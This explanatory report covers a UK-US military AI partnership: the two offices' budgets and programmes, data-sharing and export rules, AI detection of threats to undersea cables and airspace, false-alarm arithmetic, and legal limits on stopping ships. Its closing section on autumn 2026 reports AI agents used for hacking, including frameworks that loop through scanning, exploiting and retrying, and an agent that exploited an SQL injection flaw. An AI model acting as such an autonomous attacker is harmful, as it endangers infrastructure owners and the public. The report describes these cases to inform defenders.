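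According to the CDAO, GenAI.mil had more than 1.6 million users by June 2026, after about six months in operation. The office also reports that Swarm Forge worked with US Special Operations Command to develop new drone capabilities and train operators to use them in 90 days, and that Agent Network has started work with US Indo-Pacific Command. The CDAO plans to deploy the first targeting agents there within a year.

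These results are better evidence of activity than of military benefit. When GenAI.mil passed one million users, they had entered nearly 40 million prompts, an average of about 40 each. Some personnel must have used it heavily, but many had presumably tried it a few times and stopped. The Swarm Forge result is more impressive because people had trained with working equipment by the end, though the CDAO did not report how well the drones performed.

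The CDAO's total budget is hard to establish from public documents. HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO)* lists a request of $371.8 million for one line of its development budget in fiscal 2025. PubKGroup's *DoD Wants More Than $2B in Fiscal 2027* reports that the Pentagon requested more than $1.5 billion for that year to give more users access to Maven. Much of that money would go on licences for headquarters across the armed forces, so the total should not be treated as funding for the CDAO's own staff.

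### A new name and fewer public details

Cameron Stanley runs the office. He came from Amazon Web Services and was chief data officer for the Pentagon's intelligence branch from 2022 to 2024, according to CDAO's *Leadership*. GovCIO Media's *DOW Restructures AI Enterprise to Accelerate Battlefield Innovation* reported that the department was restructuring its AI operations and adopting commercial technology faster.

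In an executive order in September 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and the department renamed the CDAO accordingly on 13 November. Existing programmes and "defense partnerships" will continue without interruption, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). These presumably include the work with Britain, although the department did not list the partnerships. The change is in wording only and does not mean that the office has built a superintelligent system.

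The office's website changed along with its name, and the website may matter more to the British. Before November it listed nine officials. One was Kaleb Redden, the deputy for strategy, governance and partnerships, and so the most natural contact for an allied unit. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new site lists only Stanley and the principal deputy, Andy Mapes. An anonymous source told Vincent that Maven's programme director had left the post and that several senior jobs were empty. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running Maven.

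Vacant posts are a bigger problem than names missing from a website. British officials can still telephone people who are not listed, but a joint project needs someone on the American side with the authority to approve data releases and assign engineers.

### How the two offices compare

| | Taskforce RAID | CDAO |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Launched June 2026 | Created by a memo of December 2021 |
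| Reports to | Chief of the Defence Staff | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering |
| Head | None named in its public documents | Cameron Stanley |
| Staff | No figure published | No figure found in public documents |
| Known money | £100 million in total | $371.8 million requested for one budget line in 2025 |
| Special powers | Faster hiring, contracting and spending | Can order the release of department data |
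| Largest known result | AI models for underwater detection | GenAI.mil, more than 1.6 million users |

The CDAO is much larger than Taskforce RAID. One line of its budget request for a single year was more than twice the taskforce's whole allocation at any recent exchange rate, and the request for wider access to Maven was roughly ten times that allocation. GenAI.mil has had about ten times as many users as Britain has regular service personnel. The taskforce therefore cannot match the CDAO in money or engineers, but it could offer British data, particularly from the waters around the UK, and people who know the systems British forces use.

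Their different chains of command could cause delays. If the taskforce has a problem it goes to Knighton's office, while the CDAO goes to Emil Michael, a civilian technology official. Knighton is Chief of the Defence Staff, and his closest American counterpart, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, does not run the CDAO. The two governments would need to agree on who settles disagreements between the offices.

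Taskforce RAID's intelligence project resembles the CDAO's Maven, its planning project resembles Agent Network, and its drone swarm project resembles Swarm Forge. Only its project to map electromagnetic signals has no obvious match among the CDAO's main programmes. The offices could save time by sharing methods in the other three areas, and Taskforce RAID has more to gain because the CDAO started earlier.

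Neither office includes infrastructure protection in its published list of priorities, even though Downing Street gave it as the main purpose of the partnership. General tools may still help, because software that combines sensor data can follow a ship near a pipeline or near a battlefield. But somebody would have to train the software on the right examples and connect it to the right sensors, and that work would compete with projects that both offices have already promised.

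### What joint work would involve

The Prime Minister's Office confirmed the general aims of the joint work but none of the practical steps. The steps below are inferences from how joint military software projects usually work and from each country's published plans.

Suppose the offices want a program that flags ships behaving suspiciously near undersea cables. They would first need to agree on a data format, since one country's records might give a ship's position every ten seconds and the other's every five minutes, with different codes for the type of vessel. Engineers can write software to convert these, but labels are harder to reconcile because they record a person's judgement. If British analysts mark a ship as loitering after 30 minutes and American analysts wait two hours, the program will learn from contradictory labels for the same behaviour.

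Both ministries are making this step easier for their own reasons. Hegseth ordered managers who buy AI to require open interfaces, documented well enough for outsiders to connect other products without the original contractor's help. Healey and colleagues promised a similar approach to procurement, matching "the patterns/approach of partners and allies". The Americans are further along with their data. In January, Hegseth gave the armed services 30 days to give the CDAO current catalogues of their data, while the British letter in June described a shared data network that the ministry had not yet completed.

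#### Classification and release

Each record also has an owner who decides who may see it. American officials mark some intelligence "NOFORN", meaning they cannot release it to foreigners, and clear other material for Britain or the whole Five Eyes group. A foreign disclosure specialist normally has to approve the release of classified military information. Britain also keeps some material to itself.

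Combining sources makes this harder. If an alert draws on nine records that Britain is allowed to see and one that it isn't, the American system has to withhold the alert or remove every trace of the tenth record. A trained model raises a similar problem because it can retain details of its training data. Officials therefore have reason to treat a model trained on secret sonar recordings as secret too.

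The offices could avoid part of this problem by sharing less. Exchanging the original data would allow the most joint development, but they could instead exchange trained models without the recordings. Most cautiously, they could exchange only alerts, for example that a particular ship has stopped over a particular cable. Alerts would be the quickest to approve, but neither side's engineers could use them to find out why the other's program made a mistake.

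Hegseth's order lets the CDAO release data to cleared users, subject to security guidelines, but nothing in it exempts British staff from the usual rules on foreign disclosure. The power could still speed up a British request by helping the CDAO collect the data from another part of the department before anyone considers whether Britain may have it.

#### Export controls and the AUKUS exemption

American export rules cover knowledge and software as well as weapons. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), a company generally needs a State Department licence to send controlled technical data abroad or to show it to a foreign engineer in the United States. A British company that later wants to pass the material to a third country must get American permission again. The Commerce Department separately controls products with both civilian and military uses, including a good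 deal of AI technology.

The AUKUS countries have removed many of these obstacles among themselves. Since September 2024, an exemption has let approved organisations in the United States, Britain and Australia exchange many ITAR-controlled items without a licence for each transfer. The Commerce Department had relaxed its controls on exports to Britain and Australia earlier that year, and Britain introduced an open licence for exports to its AUKUS partners.

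The ITAR exemption applies only if the people or bodies at both ends are eligible, the item stays within the three countries, and it is not on a list of excluded technologies, which includes some missile technology. Large defence contractors will often have approval already, but the small AI companies new to the defence market that Taskforce RAID wants to attract may not.

The territorial limit also affects the agreement with Ukraine. If British engineers put a controlled American component into a detection program, the AUKUS exemption would not let them send the program to Kyiv. They would need American permission or a version without that component.

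Direct transfers between the two ministries should be simpler, because American rules exempt many exports by government departments. But companies build most of the software, and their engineers would have to talk to each other. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board is unlikely to help, since ITAR is based on legislation and run by the State Department. No public document confirms that the partnership will use the AUKUS exemption, although it would be surprising if officials ignored it.

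#### Testing and access to networks

The offices would next have to agree how well the program must work. Each could withhold some records from the developers, run the program on them, and count the missed threats and false alarms. A shared test would let Britain accept American results without repeating all the work. It would also show whether a program trained mainly on records from American waters performs badly in the North Sea, where the traffic and seabed are different.

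Healey and colleagues' published aims for Britain include identifying "priority areas for shared trials" with allies and working with the AI Security Institute on ways to evaluate any supplier's model quickly. Hegseth's memo lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that the American department should remove when they delay experiments. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reported that the department's office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

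Because of the 30-day rule, the Americans might move to a newer model before a three-month joint test finished, and the results would then apply to software they no longer used. An automated test that engineers can rerun after every update would suit both countries better, although it would take longer to set up and people would still need to examine the failures.

Finally, the program needs a network to run on. The two militaries keep their secret networks separate and pass data between them through gateways that check it. Security officials must also approve software before it can run on a network. Hegseth wants approvals from one part of his department to count in others, but his memo does not extend this to British approvals. The offices could run separate copies of the same program, set up a shared computing environment, or place British staff inside the American office. Separate copies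 would probably come first because neither country would have to open its network to the other.

The two offices could most easily begin with public ship-tracking data. Most large ships broadcast their identity and position, and companies sell records of these signals, so the offices could build and test a first program without exchanging secrets. A joint trial could start within months. A program that used American sonar recordings to find submarines would have to go through all the steps above, and could easily take years.

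## How AI can detect threats to sea lanes, undersea cables and airspace

The two offices could start with public ship-tracking data, but protecting a cable takes more than following ships, and airfields need entirely different sensors. Someone has to collect and combine data, spot unusual behaviour, identify the object, decide what to do and get there in time. AI helps most with the middle steps, where people have more data than they can read, and least with the last, where the navy needs a ship close enough to act.

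### From sensor to response

Collecting data on surface ships starts with the signals that most large ships broadcast through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). AIS is meant to prevent collisions and has no built-in check on what a crew broadcasts. A crew can switch the transmitter off, use another ship's identity or send a false position. Warships do not have to transmit. Jamming of satellite navigation, common in the Baltic, can also make an innocent ship appear miles from where it is.

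Radar, satellites and sonar can detect a ship without its crew's cooperation, but they all have gaps. Coastal radar cannot detect ships far beyond the horizon. A radar satellite can find a ship at night or through cloud, but may not pass over the same water again for hours. Underwater microphones pick up engines and propellers, though how far the sound travels depends on the water's temperature and saltiness.

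At this stage, AI mainly reduces the amount of data. An underwater drone records far more sound than it can transmit, so its software keeps the few seconds that resemble a propeller and discards the rest. If the software discards the sound of an unfamiliar submarine, analysts ashore will not know that the drone recorded it.

The next step is to combine the records, which is also the aim of Taskforce RAID's intelligence project. To match a radar contact at 2.10 with an AIS message at 2.12, software uses the ship's speed and course to predict its position at 2.12, and joins the two records if the AIS position is close enough to the prediction. It can do this for thousands of ships at once, which no team of people could.

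Combining records is also the best way to detect switched-off and faked signals. A radar contact with no matching AIS message may be a ship that has turned off its transmitter. If a ship reports a position where a satellite image shows empty water, the report is false. But many small fishing boats carry no AIS, so a missing signal is weak evidence of bad intentions. In crowded water, the software can also swap two ships' identities and attach an innocent ship's history to a hostile one.

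A program can flag unusual behaviour only if it has a model of what is usual. NATO's research centre in La Spezia, Italy, built a tool called Mainsail that analyses traffic and picks out ships that seem to have left their expected course. It does this without an operator, according to SWZ Maritime's *NATO uses AI to protect undersea cables* (2025).

This approach does not need a large collection of past attacks, which does not exist. The centre's director, Eric Pouliquen, said in a NATO video (2025) that methods of sabotage have varied, citing what Pouliquen believed was a detonation at Nord Stream and a dragged anchor elsewhere. A program trained on anchor-dragging would probably miss a diver with explosives. One that detects any unusual behaviour might catch both, but it will also flag ships avoiding a storm, repairing an engine or waiting for a berth. A saboteur who knows the normal pattern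 can also follow it until the last few minutes before an attack.

AI identifies an object, such as a trawler, a survey ship or a submarine, by comparing its image or sound with labelled examples and picking the closest match. If the object is of a new type, the program may, with high confidence, assign it to the nearest familiar category. Even a correct identification may not show whether a ship is a threat, because the same survey ship can map a cable for its owner or for someone who plans to cut it.

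An officer then decides whether to respond to the alert. AI can put the evidence on one screen and rank the options. But the officer may stop taking alerts seriously if many turn out to be false, or approve them without checking the evidence if they have been accurate for a long time.

The response can be as simple as a radio call. On 31 December 2025, the cargo ship *Fitburg* was sailing through the Gulf of Finland with its anchor down, and the crew raised it after Finnish authorities warned them, according to *Приговор по делу Fitburg* (Savenko, 2026), an article on a Russian energy-industry site. Two telecommunications lines between Finland and Estonia were damaged.

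If a suspect ship's crew ignores radio calls, the distance to the nearest patrol ship matters more than the software. A patrol ship 100 nautical miles away and travelling at 25 knots needs four hours to reach the site of the alert. In that time, a ship moving at 10 knots could drag its anchor another 40 nautical miles.

### Why most alerts are false

Hostile ships are so rare that even a very accurate detector will mostly flag innocent ones. In a hypothetical month, ships pass near a group of cables 10,000 times, and five of those passages are hostile. A detector that catches 95% of hostile passages and wrongly flags 1% of the others would raise about 100 false alarms and about five correct ones.

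The detector will catch 4.75 of the five hostile ships on average. It will also flag 1% of the 9,995 innocent ones, or about 100. Only about 4.5% of the roughly 105 alerts will therefore be real, although an officer who knew only that the detector was "95% accurate" might expect most of them to be right.

Suppose a second sensor checks every ship the first one flagged. It is less accurate than the first, catching 90% of hostile ships and wrongly flagging 5% of innocent ones. But if its errors are independent of the first sensor's, it clears 95 of the 100 false alarms and keeps about 4.3 of the 4.75 real alerts, so about 46% of the remaining alerts are real.

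| Detection method | Hostile ships flagged | Innocent ships flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 4.75 | 100 | 4.5% |
| With an independent second sensor | 4.3 | 5 | 46% |
| With a second sensor that repeats half of the first detector's false alarms | 4.3 | 50 | 8% |

The same calculation is quicker with odds. Before any alert, the odds that a ship is hostile are 5 to 9,995, or about 1 to 2,000. An alert from the first detector multiplies the odds by 95, to about 1 to 21, because the detector is 95 times as likely to flag a hostile ship as an innocent one (95% divided by 1%). An alert from the second sensor multiplies them by 18 (90% divided by 5%), to about 6 to 7.

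Multiplying the odds twice is valid only if the sensors are independent, meaning that the second is no more likely to flag an innocent ship because the first one did, and no more likely to miss a hostile ship that the first one caught. If a trawler waits over a cable while its crew mends a net, a program that uses AIS flags it for moving slowly. A second program that measures speed from satellite radar flags it too, but this only confirms that the trawler is moving slowly and adds almost no evidence that it is hostile.

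A microphone that detects the sound of an anchor scraping along the seabed would be a better check, since a trawler mending its net makes no such noise. Sensors of different types can still share a weakness, for example if a storm both slows the ships and drowns out the microphones. Two programs can also share one if their developers trained them on the same mislabelled records. This matters for the partnership because the results of a British and an American program built from the same data could be less independent than they appear.

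Requiring both sensors to agree also means missing more hostile ships. The first detector alone misses 5% of them, while the pair misses 14.5%. With 60 hostile passages a year, the first detector would miss three ships and the pair would miss nearly nine.

The invented figure of five hostile passages a month is probably too high. Windward counted at least 11 damaged cables in the Baltic over 27 months, including accidents. If only one passage in 10,000 were hostile, fewer than 1% of the first detector's alerts would be real, and about 15% of the alerts confirmed by the second sensor would be real.

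The detector can still be useful. About 105 alerts a month is three or four a day, and a watch officer could radio that many ships. The navy could save its aircraft for the nine or so that both sensors flagged. A false alarm that leads only to a radio call is a nuisance, but sending a frigate out of port is expensive, and attacking an innocent ship would be a disaster.

### Nordic Warden and NATO's watch on the Baltic

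Britain and its allies already use, or are building, several systems that cover parts of this chain. The Prime Minister's Office named none of them when it announced the partnership, so any link between them and the work of Taskforce RAID and the CDAO is a guess.

The system with the longest record is Nordic Warden, which belongs to the Joint Expeditionary Force (JEF), a British-led group of ten northern European countries. In June 2024 the JEF used 28 ships and six aircraft to watch over infrastructure from Norway's western approaches to the eastern Baltic. Members shared 99 intelligence reports and tracked 33 vessels of interest, according to the JEF's *JEF Response Option NORDIC WARDEN* (2024). These figures show how much monitoring took place but not how accurate it was, because the JEF did not report how many of the 33 vessels were doing anything wrong.

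The JEF activated Nordic Warden again in January 2025, after Estlink 2, a power cable between Finland and Estonia, was damaged on Christmas Day. AI used AIS and other data to calculate the risk from each vessel that entered one of 22 areas, including parts of the English Channel and the North Sea, according to the UK government's *Joint Expeditionary Force activates UK-led reaction system to track threats*. Staff watched from the JEF's headquarters at Northwood, near London. If a ship looked risky, the system followed it in real time and sent a warning to JEF members and NATO.

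Staff had also entered ships from Russia's "shadow fleet", the tankers it uses to get round sanctions. This is a sensible way to reduce false alarms. If all five hostile ships in the invented example were on a list of 1,000 suspects, and the detector checked only those, about a third of its alerts would be real instead of one in 22. But it would miss a saboteur who used a ship that was not on the list.

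Britain's defence ministry told Parliament in April 2026 that the JEF had handed Nordic Warden's Baltic work over to NATO's Baltic Sentry, a patrol and monitoring mission that began in January 2025 (Coaker (2026), in *Seas and Oceans*). Staff at NATO's maritime headquarters also use Mainsail, a tool developed at the CMRE centre in La Spezia. They work with it every day, although CMRE's *Critical Undersea Infrastructure and Support to Operations* still describes it as an operational prototype.

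As of mid-December 2025, NATO had detected no malign damage to Baltic infrastructure since January, according to The Moscow Times' *NATO detects no malign damage to Baltic Sea infrastructure since January* (2025), but an official warned that the threat remained. About two weeks later, the *Fitburg* dragged its anchor through the Gulf of Finland.

Tim Pietrak, a spokesman for NATO's maritime command, told reporters in Brussels in June 2026 that NATO had cut its response time to suspicious incidents in the Baltic by a factor of 17. NATO also reported fewer cases of deliberate damage (ForUA's *Операція Baltic Sentry допомогла НАТО у 17 разів пришвидшити реакцію на загрози* (2026)). It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from AI, because the Baltic Sentry operation also put more ships and aircraft on patrol, and a ship that is already nearby can respond hours sooner without any new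 software.

Windward's data on ships that drift over cables and pipelines allow a rough comparison between seas. MarineLink reported that drifting in the Baltic fell by 5% in 2025, to 526 vessels, while drifting in the North Sea rose by half. The patrols may have deterred some crews, but the Baltic total and the drop are both small enough that the change could also be ordinary variation.

### Atlantic Bastion

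Atlantic Bastion is the Royal Navy's plan to hunt submarines and protect undersea infrastructure in the North Atlantic using crewed ships, aircraft, uncrewed vessels and AI. The government presented the programme in December 2025, in *UK unveils new undersea warfare technology to counter threat from Russia*. Its first phase, Atlantic Net, is a network of sensors and underwater drones that should give warships and submarines earlier warning of threats.

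On 10 November 2026 the ministry announced a framework agreement with Ocean Infinity Solutions, a Hampshire company, to supply a surveillance service under the navy's direction. The agreement should lead to £90 million of investment (Ministry of Defence, *£90 million investment for new drones and sensors to protect undersea cables*, 2026). Before the award, Janes, a defence publisher, described the arrangement as "contractor-owned, contractor-operated".

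The arrangement is unusual. Steve Prest, a retired Royal Navy commodore, told Forces News' *Atlantic Net* that few navies, if any, contract out submarine detection, although armed forces already buy satellite images from companies.

The plan follows the same chain from sensor to response. Algorithms will sort the data first, then pass it to a remote operations centre run by the navy, where people will analyse it (Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Atlantic Bastion* (2025)). Some of the sonar may be "multistatic", meaning that one vessel sends out a pulse of sound and several others listen for the echo. The listening vessels can stay silent, which makes them harder for a submarine to locate.

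Army Recognition's *UK unveils Atlantic Bastion undersea shield as Russian activity rises* sketches how an alert could develop. An underwater glider near a cable detects a contact and reports it through the Digital Targeting Web, a planned military data network, to a frigate or an attack submarine. A P-8 patrol aircraft from RAF Lossiemouth in Scotland checks the wider area. The P-8 would be the second sensor in the false-alarm example. It would be fairly independent of the glider because it can use its own radar, cameras and sonar buoys.

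Atlantic Net is not yet working. At a conference in Oslo in November 2026, General Sir Gwyn Jenkins, the head of the Royal Navy, said it would be operational "within months", and the defence minister Luke Pollard said 2027 (Allison (2026), in *UK Atlantic Net sub-hunting network to go live within months*). Forces News understands that the navy will declare a minimum capability in September 2027 and triple the area covered by February 2028. Pollard said two years from concept to service would be about half the usual time. There will be no detection results to assess until the system is in service.

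Atlantic Net will concentrate on the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the UK, which Russian submarines pass through on their way from their Arctic bases to the Atlantic. This focus suits the threat from Russian deep-sea submersibles better than the threat from merchant ships dragging anchors in shallow water, which is how ships damaged Baltic cables in the recent cases that reached investigators. A British cable in the southern North Sea may get more protection from software that tracks ships by their AIS signals and a coastguard that can radio them than from Atlantic Net.

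Another problem is that, until more vessels are available, better sensors could detect more threats than the navy can reach. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Defence in the High North* (2026) warned in October that shortages of anti-submarine frigates, and poor availability of destroyers and submarines, could undermine the government's approach. The government plans to spend £1.3 billion by 2030 on linking crewed and uncrewed vessels. Later phases of Atlantic Bastion would give the navy its own uncrewed boats and submarines, the Type 92 and Type 93.

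The most definite plans for sharing Atlantic Net's findings are European. On the day of the Ocean Infinity announcement, the ten JEF navies signed an agreement to make their equipment work together. One country's task group could direct another's sensors and uncrewed vessels, according to the Ministry of Defence's *New Royal Navy-Led Northern Navies Initiative* (2026). NATO and JEF allies should also benefit from Atlantic Net's picture of underwater activity. The United States would be included as a NATO member, but the ministry did not mention the CDAO or the AI partnership.

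### The Digital Targeting Web

The Digital Targeting Web is meant to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the British armed forces, so that the best-placed unit can act on what another has detected. It would cover both air and sea. UK Defence Journal's *UK to link missile warning into digital targeting network* reports plans to include ballistic missile warning, and a naval part called the Maritime Fighting Web.

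The link would help protect infrastructure by passing alerts on quickly. Without it, an operator who sees a suspicious contact might have to telephone another headquarters and read out the position. But mistakes would also spread faster. If a program wrongly labels a research vessel as hostile, every unit on the network may see that label before anyone checks it.

The early versions sound modest. In January 2026 the ministry said the first elements would mainly be digital versions of selected targeting processes (Pollard (2026), in *Military Intelligence*). It planned a wider web by 2027 and had started setting up a Defence Targeting Enterprise Office to coordinate the work. Pollard declined to give a date for "full" implementation, saying the forces would need to keep developing the system.

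When an MP asked in April which month the first elements of the Digital Targeting Web would arrive, the ministry said only that it would deliver them in 2026 (Pollard (2026), in *Navy*). Even after that deadline passes at the end of December, it may be hard to tell whether the ministry has succeeded. *RUSI's Making Sense of Britain’s Digital Targeting Web*, from a London defence think tank, criticised the programme for lacking measurable objectives and found it unclear what would count as delivery in 2027. Software is never finished, as Pollard says, but the ministry could still publish how long an alert takes to travel from a sonar operator to a frigate, and whether that time is falling.

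The web is for fighting wars as well as guarding cables. Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* lists it among 26 key British programmes that develop AI for warfighting. The group, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, argues that faster targeting erodes human oversight and will lead to more civilian deaths. A network that sends a patrol boat to look at a ship can also send a missile, so people who support the first use may still object to the second.

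### Drones over airfields and energy sites

Small drones leave much less time for detection. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers two kilometres in 100 seconds, so there may be no time to telephone anyone. Drones can also look like birds on radar. Birds greatly outnumber hostile drones over most airfields, so false alarms are a problem, as they are with ships.

Several types of sensor can help detect drones. Radar picks up movement, and AI can search the signal for the faint signature of spinning rotors. Radio receivers detect the link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone following a programmed route may not need one. Cameras can distinguish a drone from a gull, except in fog. Microphones work in fog, but not well next to a noisy runway. At a power station, tall metal structures block radar and produce stray echoes.

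Britain's Ministry of Defence developed Sapient, a standard that lets sensors from different manufacturers work together. According to *SAPIENT networked autonomous sensing*, guidance from the ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, each sensor uses its own AI to analyse raw data, then sends a short message in a common format with details such as an object's track and likely type. A central program, the fusion module, combines the messages and can point other sensors at the object.

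For example, a radar might report a possible drone at low confidence. The fusion module then turns a camera towards it, and if the camera's software finds wings and feathers, the operator doesn't have to deal with the alert. Dstl acknowledges that AI at the sensor can produce false alarms and errors, and gives this as a reason for combining the sensors' results.

A common format also makes equipment easier to replace. An airport can buy a better camera from another company without rebuilding the whole system, and that company can keep its algorithms secret because Sapient covers only the messages. However, the standard does not measure how well a sensor works, so a sensor that complies with it can still send false alarms.

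Of the four British systems, Sapient is the furthest along. The ministry has adopted it as its standard for counter-drone equipment, and NATO is adopting it as the basis of its own. At one NATO exercise, engineers used it to connect 17 sensor modules from different suppliers to seven decision-making modules, in some cases with no integration work. In April 2026 the British company Cambridge Pixel demonstrated Sapient-compatible radar software at another NATO exercise, in Romania (Defence Online, 2026). NATO plans to use this series of exercises to move counter-drone equipment out of the experimental stage faster (JATEC, *Layered Counter-UAS Initiative (LCI-X) is Building NATO’s Approach to a Fast-Moving Threat*, 2026).

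Dutch forces also used equipment that followed the Sapient standard to protect the NATO summit in The Hague in June 2025, and intercepted numerous unauthorised drones, according to Unmanned Airspace's *SAPIENT helps intercept drones at NATO summit*. This is better evidence than an exercise because the flights were not staged. The evidence would be stronger with a count of the drones that got through and the false alarms. Guarding a summit for two days is also easier than guarding a refinery all year, where staff get tired and budgets are smaller.

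Detecting a drone may be easier than stopping it safely. Jamming its radio link or satellite navigation can disrupt equipment at the airport or power station it is threatening. Shooting it down over a fuel depot could drop wreckage on the depot. AI can estimate where the wreckage would fall and suggest the safest moment to act, but sometimes the best option will be to stop flights and wait.

Counter-drone work also has the clearest existing link with the United States. In March 2026 the Department of War and the Ministry of Defence signed a declaration of intent to set common data standards for this work (Scher (2026), in *US, UK set joint counter-drone technology standards*). An American task force, JIATF 401, led the effort and will require products in its online marketplace to follow the new standards. Scher does not mention Sapient, so it is unclear whether the two countries plan to use,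 adapt or replace it. Taskforce RAID and the CDAO could build on the declaration instead of agreeing on a data format from scratch.

### Proving who did it and stopping a ship

Good sensors can show that a ship crossed a cable at the moment it broke, but not whether the captain meant to break it or a government ordered it. This limit has mattered a great deal in recent Baltic cases.

In November 2026 the Helsinki District Court sentenced the *Fitburg*'s Russian captain to three and a half years in prison and its boatswain to two years and ten months. The verdict was not yet final when the court announced it. Euronews ran the headline *Finnish court jails Russian captain over Baltic Sea cable sabotage* (2026), but the court's public statement did not establish that the Russian state was involved, as Savenko points out, and the captain's nationality does not prove that Moscow gave an order.

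Swedish prosecutors reached a different conclusion about another ship, the *Vezhen*. They found that its anchor had broken a cable between Sweden and Latvia, but blamed weather, faulty equipment and the crew's actions, and released the ship in February 2025. A detection program could have correctly flagged both ships, and its alerts might have looked much the same.

AI can help investigators by keeping a complete record of a ship's movements and finding similar behaviour on its earlier voyages. But a risk score is poor evidence on its own, since a court will want evidence such as radar tracks and the ship's anchor. Governments may also hesitate to produce their best sonar recordings, because these would show Russia what allied sensors can detect. Western officials told Reuters that the device Russian crews were practising with near Svalbard is designed to disable cables without leaving traces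 that identify who did it. If it works, records of which vessels were nearby at the time may be the only evidence.

The law limits what a navy can do with an alert. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a ship on the high seas is normally under the authority of the country whose flag it flies. A foreign warship may board it without that country's consent only in a few situations, such as when there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship is engaged in piracy or has no nationality. Suspected damage to a cable is not one of them. Maritime Danmark's *NATO øger bevogtning i Østersøen* noted when Baltic Sentry began that NATO cannot intervene proactively against ships in international waters.

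Coastal states have more power within 12 nautical miles of shore, where they can act against a ship whose passage threatens their security. Much of a long cable lies further out. There, the country whose flag the ship flies can give permission to board, but asking takes time, and a government that wants to protect the saboteur can refuse. A ship flying a false flag is easier to stop because a navy may board it to check its nationality.

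Navies also cannot count on convictions to deter other crews. In October 2025 a Helsinki court dismissed charges against officers of the *Eagle S*, the tanker that Finnish authorities suspected of damaging the Estlink 2 power cable, because it found that Finland had no jurisdiction. The same court convicted the *Fitburg*'s officers a year later, so the outcome seems to depend heavily on the details of each case.

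Warships and other government ships on non-commercial service have complete immunity from boarding on the high seas. That covers the vessels of GUGI, the Russian military directorate that ran the exercise near Svalbard. A country can use force in self-defence against an armed attack, but this is hard to justify when a cable is severed and the culprit is unclear. Governments can still let Russia know that they are watching. MarineLink reported that during the confrontation near Svalbard, British and Norwegian officials took their findings to Moscow, hoping Russia would hesitate to use a weapon that others knew about.

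## Cyber attacks on infrastructure and the agencies that handle them

Neither government has published anything showing that the partnership covers hacking. The Prime Minister's Office mentioned sea lanes and air space, and named two military offices that do not defend civilian networks. No British or American official appears to have said since then that the work includes cyber defence. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) kept close to the official wording a day later. A Greek defence news site said in the headline of *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (Δημητράτος, 2026) that the partnership would protect against cyber attacks, but that seems to be the site's own interpretation.

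The choice of offices also suggests that the partnership is not about hacking. Downing Street named neither US Cyber Command nor Britain's Cyber and Specialist Operations Command, the obvious military partners for joint work on defending networks.

The two governments could still add cyber defence later, because the British definition of critical infrastructure includes networks and systems. An AI tool that the CDAO built to find flaws in military software might also help a British water company. But another body would have to provide it to the company, since neither office has authority over the water industry.

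### Who deals with a hacked water company

If hackers got into the control room of an English water company, the company would call the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. NCSC staff can help work out what happened and warn other companies, but they cannot fine anyone. The Drinking Water Inspectorate enforces the 2018 regulations, which require the company to report a serious incident within 72 hours. Other sectors have their own regulators, such as Ofgem for gas and electricity. The National Crime Agency and the police would look for the hackers.

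The National Protective Security Authority, part of MI5, handles physical security, including the risk that someone bribes an employee to plug in an infected device.

The United States splits the work similarly. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian body in the Department of Homeland Security, advises infrastructure owners and helps them respond to attacks. The FBI investigates the attacks. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks.

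| Task | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Advising owners, helping after an attack | NCSC | CISA |
| Criminal investigation | National Crime Agency and police | FBI |
| Foreign signals intelligence | GCHQ | NSA |
| Enforcing security rules | Sector regulators, such as Ofgem | Sector bodies, such as the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission |
| Advice on physical security | National Protective Security Authority | CISA |
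| Military AI | Taskforce RAID | CDAO |

The NSA, like the CDAO, is part of the Department of War, so it is the most likely link between the partnership and cyber defence. But the NSA and GCHQ already work together and don't need a new partnership to share warnings.

### What the agencies saw in autumn 2026

On 24 November the NCSC warned in a blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, of "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", which connect a language model to hacking tools. Security staff originally used such software to find weak points in their own networks by attacking them.

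A framework runs a model in a loop. The model scans a target, picks a possible weakness and tries to exploit it. If the attempt fails, it reads the error message, changes the request and tries again. When it finds a password, it tests the password on other systems.

A hacker using AI may need to do very little. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, cites Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, who described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked an AI agent to find a way in. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and used an SQL injection flaw, an old type of mistake that lets a stranger send commands to a database through a website.

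NCSC officials stressed that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attacks differed from earlier ones in speed, persistence and cost. The agency singled out a framework called Artex, which was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October. The frameworks generate a lot of network activity, so defenders can spot them easily for now, though future versions might be stealthier.

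The size of the rise is hard to know because press accounts of the warning give no count of attacks. Officials' view had also changed quickly. Three weeks earlier, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had predicted a surge in incidents. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had by then seen software companies fixing many more flaws, but no matching rise in attacks that exploited them.

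In the United States, CISA's alert of 30 November, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), reported similar attacks, with "numerous incidents" at federal, state and local bodies and at critical infrastructure organisations. Greig's *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026) reports that a spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies the attackers had breached. CISA agreed with the NCSC that the frameworks do not change attackers' techniques or the flaws they look for.

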